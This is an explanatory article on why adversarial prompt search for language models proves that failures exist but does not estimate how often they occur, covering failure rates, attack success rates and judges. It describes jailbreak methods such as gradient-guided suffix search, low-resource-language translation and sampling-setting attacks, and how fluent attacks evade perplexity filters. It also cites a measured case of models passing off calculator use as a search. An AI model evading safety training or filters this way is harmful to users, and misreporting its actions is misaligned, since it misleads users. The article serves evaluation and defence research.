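# Why adversarial input search does not yield failure-rate estimates for language models

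## Whether a failure exists and how often it happens

Adversarial search is any procedure that optimises or selects inputs to make a model fail. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and testers check those refusals largely by trying one wording after another, by hand or with a program, until an input gets past the training. Suppose a tester working this way finds a prompt that makes a model give instructions for producing a toxic gas. She reports it to the manager who runs the service, who asks how many of tomorrow's requests will end like that. The tester can't answer, because she has shown only that the failure exists. Its frequency depends on what people will type tomorrow, which she did not study.

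Researchers drew the same distinction earlier for image classifiers. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) contrasted worst-case methods, which measure the largest error in a permitted region around an image, with averaging the error over images and random changes to them. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defined average-case robustness as the probability that a classifier's answer stays the same when random noise is added to an image. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below one. Language models add a complication because most of them can give different answers to the same input.

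### Prompts, responses and judges

Here, a prompt means all the text the model has when it starts to answer: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to one fixed response. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random with the probabilities the model assigned. A sampled response is one complete answer produced by these random draws, and the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time.

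A judge then determines whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as a list of refusal phrases to look for) or another model. The last component is the input distribution, D, which assigns each prompt x the probability p(x) with which it reaches the model in the setting of interest.

A prompt's elicitation probability, r(x), is the probability that the judge labels a sampled response to it a failure. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). In practice, one estimates r(x) by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand responses and taking the fraction labeled failures.

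### The failure rate and the worst case

The manager's number is the failure rate, F. It is the average of r(x) over prompts drawn from D:

F = Σ p(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts x

The tester's search aims at the worst case, which is the largest r(x) over all the inputs that the rules allow:

worst case = max r(x), over all allowed prompts x

An invented service that only ever receives five prompts shows how the two calculations go.

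| Prompt x | p(x) | r(x) | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cookery question | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A question about which cleaning products are safe to mix | 0.0989 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| A plain request for the toxic-gas instructions | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 |
| The same request, presented as homework | 0.000099 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| The same request plus the odd string of characters that the tester found | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

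F is the sum of p(x) times r(x) over all the rows, which is about 8.8 failures per million requests. The worst case is the largest r(x) in the table, 0.9, and does not depend on p(x). The tester's prompt fails nine times in ten but accounts for only about a tenth of the failures, because one request in a million contains it. More than half come from the homework version, which fails one time in twenty but appears far more often.

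No one can write out this table for a real model, because there are too many possible prompts. F therefore has to come from a sample, and the worst case from a search guided by the model's gradients or a person's intuition. The worst case also depends on which prompts are allowed. A tester who may rewrite the system prompt searches a larger set than one who can only type into the chat window, and may find a worse case.

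Under random sampling, almost any string of tokens has some tiny probability, so r(x) is above zero for many prompts that no one would call dangerous. Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimated r(x) for one harmful request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model at 5 in a trillion, so strictly speaking, a failure exists for that request. But an attacker cares whether some allowed prompt has an r(x) high enough to be worth the trouble, which is why the worst case is a number rather than a yes or no.

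### Chance in the inputs and chance in the outputs

Whether a future request ends in failure depends on two random draws, the prompt that arrives and the response the model samples. The failure rate F averages over both. Experiments often hold one of them fixed, and it helps to know which.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often small models produce a particular next token on prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters or of tokens from Python code. They ran the models at temperature 0, where each prompt either always produces the token or never does. This means r(x) is always 0 or 1, and F is the share of prompts that produce the token. The tokens they picked came up between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion, so they ran about four billion random prompts per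 distribution through each model to learn the true values.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, without changing their wording. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests a model should refuse. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most probable tokens, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. Over 10,000 samples, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The 74 percent figure is not a failure rate, because a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a request with 5,000. It shows that r(x) was small but positive for most of these requests, where a single response would have suggested zero.

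Rare judging errors could inflate the 74 percent figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would, over 10,000 samples per request, flag about 63 percent of safe requests at least once. But the same judge flagged only 17.9 percent of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on that model's answers is at most about 2 in 100,000. Unless it errs much more often on Llama's style of answer, most of the 74 percent is real.

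The split between inputs and outputs matters because very different models can have the same F. Suppose one model always fails on one request in a million and never on the rest, while another fails on every request with a probability of one in a million. Both have an F of one in a million. Only users who send a bad prompt see the first model fail, and they see it every time, whereas anyone can make the second model fail by asking often enough. A test that samples one response per prompt can't distinguish these models. Distinguishing them requires repeated samples from the same prompts. Real models lie somewhere in between, and Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one failure over a large batch of queries can be high even when no single query has a high r(x).

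r(x) depends on the exact wording of a request, not just its topic. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated r(x) was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. A single rate for "requests about xenophobia" would be wrong by orders of magnitude for most of what people type, so the input distribution has to cover how people phrase requests as well as what they want.

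### A failure rate belongs to a model, a distribution and a judge

In the formula, the failure rate F depends on what users ask as well as on the model, so it isn't a fixed property of the model, as the phrase "the model's failure rate" suggests. Suppose users of the invented service start making the plain toxic-gas request ten times as often, in place of some of the cookery questions. With the same model, F rises from 8.8 to 26.8 per million.

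Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. One of their 20 categories was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. For GPT-5.4 they measured 35.2 cases per 100,000. This figure is F, or close to it, for a narrow setting. The traffic came from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, and it excluded enterprise accounts, the API, the Codex coding product, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. A company that builds on the API therefore can't assume the figure applies to its own product. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often changed more from week to week within one model's deployment than when a new model replaced the old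 one. They note that OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this movement.

The system prompt and the temperature both change r(x), so Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such settings as part of the system under test. On its alignment blog, OpenAI likewise describes its production rates as facts about the deployed system rather than the model in isolation.

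The judge can matter more than either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0 percent when the judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7 percent when a language model scored whether each response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. In a set of 50 responses that the researchers read from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help with the request. These rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary traffic, but r(x) depends on the judge in the same way there.

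Chouldechova and colleagues use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity that someone wants a measured number to estimate. For the manager, the estimand is probably F as a careful expert would score it under the company's policy, but the measurement gives F as the judge scores it. When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce more false failures than there are real ones. On the invented service, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 adds about 100 false failures per million responses to the 8.8 real ones.

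F also counts every failure equally, however severe it is. Williams and colleagues address this by giving each of their 20 categories its own grading instructions and rate, which seems sensible because a single rate covering both calculator hacking and sexual content would be hard to act on.

### Who needs which answer

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and because he chooses what to send, it doesn't matter how rarely anyone else would send it. Jones and colleagues note that for high-stakes risks, a single failure can be catastrophic. Wu and Hilton add that inputs that are very rare today can become common when the input distribution shifts, especially when an adversary causes the shift. For people concerned about these risks, knowing that a failure exists is useful even without an estimate of how often it happens.

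An operator has to decide whether to release a model, how many people to assign to reviewing complaints, and whether the new version is worse than the old one. These decisions depend on failure rates, and at current volumes even a low rate means many failures. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, the invented service's rate of 8.8 failures per million messages would produce about 22,000 failures a day. ChatGPT has grown since, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's newer count in July 2026.

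OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) treats stress-testing and frequency estimation as separate goals of pre-release testing. Its method for estimating frequency replays recent conversations with the new model, and can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that limit would still happen 12,500 times a day if the rate held across all 2.5 billion daily messages.

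## Why the worst input found does not determine the average

The tester found her toxic-gas prompt by searching for it, but the manager wanted an average failure rate. A search program returns the worst input it finds, which does not determine that average.

### The search loop

Nearly all search programs start with a set of candidate inputs and score each one by how close it brings the model to failing. They repeatedly try candidates and keep the ones that score higher. When the search budget runs out, they return the highest-scoring input they found.

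The elicitation probability r(x) is a poor score. If it is about one in a million for every prompt near the starting point, a hundred sampled responses to each prompt will almost always contain no failures, so the program can't tell a helpful change from a useless one. Many programs therefore use the log-probability of a target response. The tester writes a response that a failing model would give, or only its opening words, and the program computes the model's probability of producing those words after a given prompt. This probability is practically never zero, takes one run of the model to compute, and changes a little with each change to the prompt.

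Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known search of this kind. They left the harmful request as it was and appended a suffix, a string of extra tokens that the program could change. Their target was an opening in which the model agrees to the request, because a model that has begun to agree will usually carry on. The program minimises the loss

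L(x) = −log P(target opening | prompt x)

over all possible suffixes. P is the probability that the model gives to an output. It has nothing to do with p(x), the probability that the prompt reaches the model. In each round, the program uses the gradient of the loss to pick out promising single-token replacements, tries a batch of them, and continues from the one with the lowest loss. When the budget runs out, it returns one suffix.

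Zou and colleagues got harmful responses from the open model Vicuna for 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes they optimised on small open models also worked on commercial models, for up to 84 percent of requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent on PaLM-2 and 2.1 percent on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but later searches still use the same approach.

Other programs use a second language model to write whole prompts in plain language. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who has a fixed amount of computing for this and must choose between many prompts from a model that needs little computing and fewer from one that needs more. She wants the single prompt with the highest elicitation probability, which is the worst case from the previous section with a limit on computing. A cruder approach is to alter the request at random, sample a response, and repeat until an attempt succeeds.

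Angell and colleagues point out that many attack programs sample only one response per input. This makes a success hard to interpret. A program that tries 10,000 random variants, each with an r(x) of one in a thousand, will collect about ten "successful" prompts, which are no more likely to produce a failure than the other 9,990. To learn r(x) for a prompt the search has found, the tester has to sample more responses to it.

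### Where the input distribution drops out

The failure rate F is the sum of p(x) · r(x) over all prompts x. The search score is a proxy for r(x) alone, and the objective normally omits p(x). Two prompts with the same score therefore rank equally in the search, even if users send one of them a thousand times a day and never send the other.

In one version of their method, Zou and colleagues added up the loss over a list of requests and several models to find a suffix that works on many requests. This sum resembles an average, but the researchers chose the requests and counted each one equally, so it doesn't reflect the mix of requests that users send.

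Gradient-guided searches drift into gibberish when nothing keeps p(x) high. Researchers have measured this drift using perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under some language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was one in a thousand.

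Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran Zou and colleagues' published code on 67 harmful requests and used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of the resulting 1,407 prompts. Nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000. After the researchers excluded prompts whose suffix was still the program's starting text, all the rest were above 200. Another 79 jailbreaks, written by people, had about the same perplexity as ordinary text. A classifier they trained on perplexity and length detected 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in its test set and none of the 23 human-written ones.

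High perplexity makes a prompt easy to filter out. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) rejected any prompt with a perplexity above the highest in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. At most 1 percent of the suffix prompts got through on any of five models. The filter also rejected 6 to 9 percent of ordinary instructions, depending on the version.

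An attacker who expects such a filter has a reason to put fluency into the objective, and this is the one common case in which something like p(x) enters a search. Jain and colleagues tried it with a weighted sum of the two losses:

L(x) = (1 − α) · L_target(x) + α · L_perplexity(x)

As they raised α, the weight on fluency, the attack's success fell quickly, soon dropping below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. They attributed this to the weak optimisers available at the time, and later programs have done better. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attack prompts from five families of search programs, three of which produce text with perplexities in the normal range. They then picked 1,012 harmless prompts to match the perplexities of those three families. On the combined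 set, perplexity separated attacks from harmless prompts no better than chance. Because they chose the harmless prompts to produce this result, it shows that harmless prompts with such perplexities exist, but not that they are typical of ordinary traffic.

Google found something similar with its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers instructions that attackers hide in material such as emails. It reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produced readable text. Because such filters are now an established defence, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls perplexity a de facto constraint on attacks.

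Fluency is still a poor substitute for p(x). Perplexity depends on how likely a text is in general, whereas p(x) is how likely it is to arrive at a particular service. A well-formed request for toxic-gas instructions may have about the same perplexity as a well-formed question about soup, but a cookery service gets far more questions about soup. Ordinary prompts can also have high perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas found some with perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks, and the high scores tended to come from very short prompts, code, mathematics and languages other than English.

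Even if the tester knew p(x) exactly and set the program to maximise p(x) · r(x), the program would return only the largest single term in the sum for F. On the invented service with five prompts, that term comes from the homework version of the toxic-gas request, which accounts for more than half the failures, so finding it would be quite useful. But a real model can receive so many different prompts that the largest term may be a tiny fraction of F. To get F, the tester has to add up the terms or sample from them. Wu and Hilton built an estimator from a gradient-guided search by reweighting its draws, but they had to specify p(x) first.

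### The maximum is a ceiling for the average

Mathematically, the worst case does limit the failure rate, though only from above. Replace every r(x) in the formula for F by the largest one:

F = Σ p(x) · r(x) ≤ max r(x) · Σ p(x) = max r(x)

The last step holds because the probabilities p(x) add up to one. The maximum has to cover every prompt that can arrive, because the maximum over a smaller set might be lower than F.

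If the true maximum failure probability is zero, the average F must also be zero. No other maximum determines F. For example, a maximum of one, reached at some prompt x*, implies only that F ≥ p(x*), where p(x*) is the probability that x* occurs. F is then above zero if x* can occur at all, but it could be as low as one in a trillion or as high as one.

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) makes the same point about image classifiers. Its worst-case and probabilistic definitions of robustness are equivalent when the tolerated error rate is zero, but Zhang and colleagues think zero is usually the wrong rate to require. For example, engineers accept that a wireless network loses some messages, as long as it doesn't happen too often.

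For language models that sample their responses, a maximum of zero is hardly attainable. A search returns the highest value it found, which may be well below the true maximum. F is also below the true maximum, so it can be smaller or larger than the value found. Suppose a search confined to a small, unusual part of the input space finds no r(x) above 0.3. F could still be about 0.5, because the model might give dangerous answers to half of all ordinary questions.

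### Two models with the same search result

Two invented models show how wide the gap can be. The search program uses a fixed random seed, so it makes the same choices whenever the scores are the same. It starts from the toxic-gas request and changes only the suffix.

Model A is safe on every input except the toxic-gas request followed by one particular suffix, to which it always responds with the instructions. Suffixes similar to that one make the target response slightly more probable, so the program can follow these increases until it finds that suffix.

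Model B is a copy of model A, modified to give a dangerous answer to one in a hundred questions about which cleaning products are safe to mix. The modification never affects prompts that begin with the toxic-gas request, so B answers those as A does.

Every prompt the program tries begins with the toxic-gas request, so every score and gradient it computes is the same for B as for A. It therefore finds the same suffix after the same number of steps, with the same r(x) of 1.

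Now suppose that one request in a trillion contains the bad suffix, and one in ten is a question about cleaning products.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt found | toxic-gas request plus suffix | toxic-gas request plus suffix |
| r(x) of that prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate F | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ |
| Failures at 2.5 billion messages a day | one in about 400 days | 2.5 million a day |

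The failure rates differ by a factor of a billion, and nothing that the program recorded could have shown it.

A real model handles all prompts with one set of weights and has no switch in front, so a weakness that a suffix exploits may well show up elsewhere. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked across many requests and even across models from different companies, so a model's behaviour on one prompt isn't independent of its behaviour on others. Models in which a search quickly finds a failure may also fail more often in ordinary use. But a search result alone doesn't show this, and someone would have to establish it by measuring F for a good number of models and comparing it with the search results. The comparison could then support a prediction for a new model, and the same data would show how large the prediction's error is.

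### How many suffixes fail

It may seem that if a search finds a failing suffix quickly, failing suffixes must be common. Counting them shows why this doesn't follow.

Wu and Hilton's small models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so 50,000 is a realistic round number. A suffix of 20 tokens can then take

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

different forms. Suppose that 10⁶⁰ of them make the model fail. That is an enormous number, ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. As a share of all suffixes it is 10⁶⁰ / 10⁹⁴ = 10⁻³⁴. A computer that had tested a billion random suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in ten million of hitting a single failure.

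A guided search can find a failing input even when such inputs are very rare. Jain and colleagues put Zou and colleagues' search budget at 513,000 model evaluations across two models. The search needs so few because it starts each step from the best suffix so far and uses the gradient to choose the next change, instead of sampling inputs. It can therefore reach a rare failure as long as the score improves along the way.

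How quickly the search succeeds depends heavily on whether there is such a path. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. To compare this with the suffixes, suppose the hash model fails when the first 113 bits of its output are all zero. This happens for about one input in 10³⁴, the same share as before. Because a small change to the input scrambles the output completely, the program can't find a failure by gradually improving a candidate, and it would need to try about 10³⁴ inputs on average. Failures are equally common in both cases, but finding one in the hash model takes more than 10²⁸ times as much effort.

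The 10⁻³⁴ isn't a failure rate either, because users don't type tokens uniformly at random. Under the real input distribution, the total probability of the failing suffixes might be far lower, since people rarely type strings of unrelated tokens, or far higher, if someone has posted one on a forum and others paste it in.

### Adding up the failures found

A search does give a lower bound on F. No term p(x) · r(x) is negative, so leaving terms out can only make the sum smaller. If the tester has found k distinct failing prompts, then

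F ≥ p(x₁) · r(x₁) + p(x₂) · r(x₂) + … + p(xₖ) · r(xₖ)

This lower bound holds whatever the model does on other prompts. On the five-prompt service, the one failing prompt the tester found gives a lower bound of 0.9 failures per million, about a tenth of the true rate. That is reasonably close, but it depends on the service having only five prompts.

Even natural prompts give a lower bound on the failure rate F that is too small to be useful. A natural request of 40 tokens with a perplexity of 30 has a probability of 30⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁹. If a thousand such prompts failed every time, they would show only that F is at least about 10⁻⁵⁶. A billion would raise the bound to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

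F might be one in a thousand. There are roughly 10⁵⁹ requests of this length and perplexity. If one in a thousand of them fails, the failing set has about 10⁵⁶ members, of which the tester has found a thousand. F depends on the total probability of the failing set, and any list that a person or program could write down adds almost nothing to that total.

By the same arithmetic, a tiny p(x) for the prompt found is no evidence that F is small. A user will almost certainly never type a long, elaborate jailbreak prompt word for word, but the exact wording of nearly every long message that users send tomorrow is also extremely improbable beforehand. The operator needs to know how often people send anything that works in the same way as the prompt found.

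Some prompts do recur word for word, mostly short ones and ones that people copy from each other. If a particular jailbreak makes up one in a million messages and succeeds half the time, then F is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. This bound is useful, but the search provides only the jailbreak's success rate, and the operator gets its frequency from usage logs.

Counting categories of prompts instead of exact strings does not solve the problem. "Requests for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes" is a category with a measurable share of traffic, but multiplying that share by the r(x) of the failing prompt does not give the category's contribution to the failure rate, because the search picked that wording for its high r(x). On Phi-4, the worst of Angell and colleagues' rewrites of this request had an r(x) of 0.19. If the original and the 25 rewrites were all equally common, the average for the category could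 be anything from 0.007, if only the worst wording fails noticeably, to 0.18, if the other rewrites are nearly as bad. To narrow this range, someone has to randomly sample wordings from the category and test them.

### An image classifier with a flat boundary

In at least one setting, the failure rate can be inferred from the nearest failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared two ways of finding an image classifier's errors. One is to search for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and the other is to add random noise to the image and count how often the classifier errs.

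An image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the classifier is right on one side of a flat boundary and wrong everywhere on the other side, and let d be the distance from the clean image to that boundary. The noise is Gaussian, which means that it adds to each number an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Of all this noise, only the part that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions, and the classifier errs when it exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore

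μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives Ford and colleagues' formula:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1 percent and noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 3,072 numbers each, a typical noisy image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used this to argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising, because a classifier that errs on 1 percent of noisy images should have errors very close to the original.

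The formula can also be used to calculate the error rate from the distance to the nearest error. A tester who finds the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 could infer an error rate of 1 percent without sampling any noise, which would make adversarial search a method for estimating failure rates.

Real classifiers come fairly close to this picture. Ford and colleagues tested several networks. For each image, they compared the distance to the nearest error they could find and the noise level at which the network erred 1 percent of the time. Most images lay near the predicted line. A network trained on adversarial examples departed from the line the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

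Even so, the backward calculation can be far off. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest error of that type would be at a distance of 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189. With 0.189, the formula for μ gives an error rate of 0.9 percent, nine times the measured one. A distance that is off by less than a quarter changes the rate ninefold because the tail of the bell curve falls so steeply.

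If the boundary isn't assumed to be flat, only a one-way bound remains. Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the failing region. If the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. A high error rate therefore means that errors must be close, but errors can also be close when the rate is low, since the failing region could consist of thin slivers that pass near every image and contain almost no volume. If one knew that the nearest errors were far away, one could use the theorem to cap the error rate. A search can't show this, because there may be a nearer error than the one it finds.

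The backward calculation therefore requires conditions that text doesn't meet. It needs a measure of distance under which the inputs seen in use scatter around a known point like Gaussian noise. Users write requests in their own words rather than by adding noise to a central prompt, and the resulting distribution has no simple formula. There is also no agreed limit on the size of changes to a prompt. Vision researchers keep changes small so that a person won't notice them, but, as Jain and colleagues remark, nobody inspects the inputs to a language model, so an attacker can add as much text as the model will accept. A suffix search doesn't look for the smallest change, and the distance it covers has no particular meaning.

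The calculation also needs a failing region that continues smoothly beyond its nearest point. Angell and colleagues' rewrites suggest that failing regions in text are not smooth in this way. The request with an r(x) of 5 in a trillion on Phi-4 asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. A rewrite with the word "belittle" raised r(x) to 1.5 in a thousand, some 300 million times higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewrite of the same request raised r(x) about 10,000-fold, from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. On Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate went from zero to 0.14. A reader would call all of these the same question, so the r(x) of one prompt is a poor predictor of r(x) for even its closest neighbours.

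### What a successful search establishes

A successful search proves that a failure exists. One prompt is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model cannot be made to give certain instructions. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice, so how much a failure matters depends on who might send the prompt.

The tester can also rerun the failing case. She can sample it a thousand times to estimate its r(x), shorten it to see which part matters, and check whether the next version of the model still fails on it. Developers can train on it too. Wu and Hilton describe adversarial training, the standard remedy, as finding an input on which the model does badly and then training on it. They add that a model hardened against one search method often gains little protection against others, so fixing one case does not guarantee that the model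 will handle the cases the search missed.

Researchers can also use collections of found attacks to build and test filters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used theirs for a detector that tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token and raises an alarm when that uncertainty stays above its usual level. On Llama-2-7B, about 80 percent of its alarms fell inside the adversarial suffix, against 17 to 46 percent for filters based on perplexity. But half of the prompts in their main benchmark were attacks. In traffic where attacks are rare, a much larger share of the alarms would be false, so a filter's performance also depends on the input distribution.

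Finally, a search shows how much effort an attack took. Jain and colleagues propose describing attackers by the number of model evaluations they can run, and estimate that a suffix search takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. That is still a small amount of computing time. Alon and Kamfonas needed 50 hours on one graphics processor for their 1,407 prompts, or about two minutes each. Such figures are useful for judging whether an attacker would bother, but they apply to one search program and one model, and a better program can quickly lower them. They also apply only to the first attacker, because anyone who comes across a working suffix can paste it in without running a search.

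## What an attack success rate counts

A search program works on one harmful request at a time. To test a model more broadly, researchers run the search on a list of requests and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the search worked. Readers easily mistake the ASR for how often the model fails, because it is a percentage with "rate" in its name.

Nguyen and colleagues write out the usual definition. For a list of n requests and at most N responses to each,

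ASR = (number of requests with at least one response that the judge labels a success) / n

Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because the fraction counts requests rather than attacks. Suppose a tester sends 100 attack prompts for each of 50 requests and gets one success on each of 25 requests and none on the other 25. Her ASR is 50 percent, although only 25 of her 5,000 prompts, or one in 200, succeeded.

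### The requests on the list

The n requests usually come from a benchmark. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes the ASR over 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a widely used collection. Nguyen and colleagues use 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench. Each entry counts equally, as in Zou and colleagues' sum over several requests, so the ASR does not depend on the input distribution D here either. Two services that run the same model with the same settings get the same ASR, even if one receives a harmful request in every tenth message and the other in every millionth.

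*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that use outside tools, acknowledges that the attack success rate measures only how susceptible a model is once an attack reaches it. The paper notes that real-world exploitability also depends on how common the attack is, who has the access to carry it out, and what it costs.

Some lists also contain requests that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies. Without any attack, the models' ASRs on this list ranged from 0.31 to 0.52, and in a few categories, such as adult content, they reached 0.8 to 0.94. One adult-content request was for tips on using adult dating apps.

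Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten began with "Can you", so a model could say yes and ask for details without producing anything the policy prohibits. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on such uses. Many of those successes may have been answers that didn't violate the policy.

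A similar problem affected the ASR before chatbots. In research on text classifiers, it meant the share of correctly classified inputs for which a program found an edit that changed the classifier's answer. Counting such an edit as a success assumes that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, used GPT-4 to check the edits of five attacks on a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. For four of the attacks, about 40 percent or more of the edits had also changed the correct answer. When they excluded these edits and those that a detector caught, one attack's success rate against the model GPT2-XL fell from 94.9 to 6 percent. They had trained the detector on that attack, which exaggerates the drop, but even the least affected attack's success rate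 fell by 51.5 percentage points on this task.

### One try or many

The ASR also depends on how many tries the attack gets. Let x be the prompt that the attack sends for a given request, and r(x) its elicitation probability, as before. If the responses are independent, the ASR with a single try and the ASR with N tries estimate these two quantities:

one-shot ASR = (1/n) · Σ r(x)

ASR@N = (1/n) · Σ [1 − (1 − r(x))^N]

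Here, (1 − r(x))^N is the probability that all N responses are harmless. The one-shot formula looks like the formula for the failure rate F, with 1/n in place of p(x). If the n prompts were a random sample from D, the one-shot ASR would estimate F. Even then, ASR@N would overestimate F, because a user who asks once gets a harmful response with probability r(x), not 1 − (1 − r(x))^N.

The number of tries can change the result almost completely. In an invented list of 100 requests, 70 have an r(x) of 0.01, 20 have 0.1 and 10 have 0.9. The table also includes a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds only if ten responses in a row are harmful.

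| An attack succeeds if | Probability for one request | ASR on the invented list |
|---|---|---|
| all of 10 responses are harmful | r(x)^10 | 3.5% |
| a single response is harmful | r(x) | 11.7% |
| at least one of 50 responses is harmful | 1 − (1 − r(x))^50 | 58% |
| at least one of 392 responses is harmful | 1 − (1 − r(x))^392 | 99% |

The 392 in the last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies only sampling settings such as the temperature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' suffix search, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But for the suffix search, they optimised a suffix for 500 steps and then sampled one response. For Generation Exploitation, they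 sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and the judge assessed only the one that a scoring model rated most harmful.

If a request has a 1 percent chance of success per try, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the scores of 0.89 and 0.31 aren't enough to show that. They suggest a fairer test that also gives the suffix search 392 tries, using the intermediate suffixes from its search.

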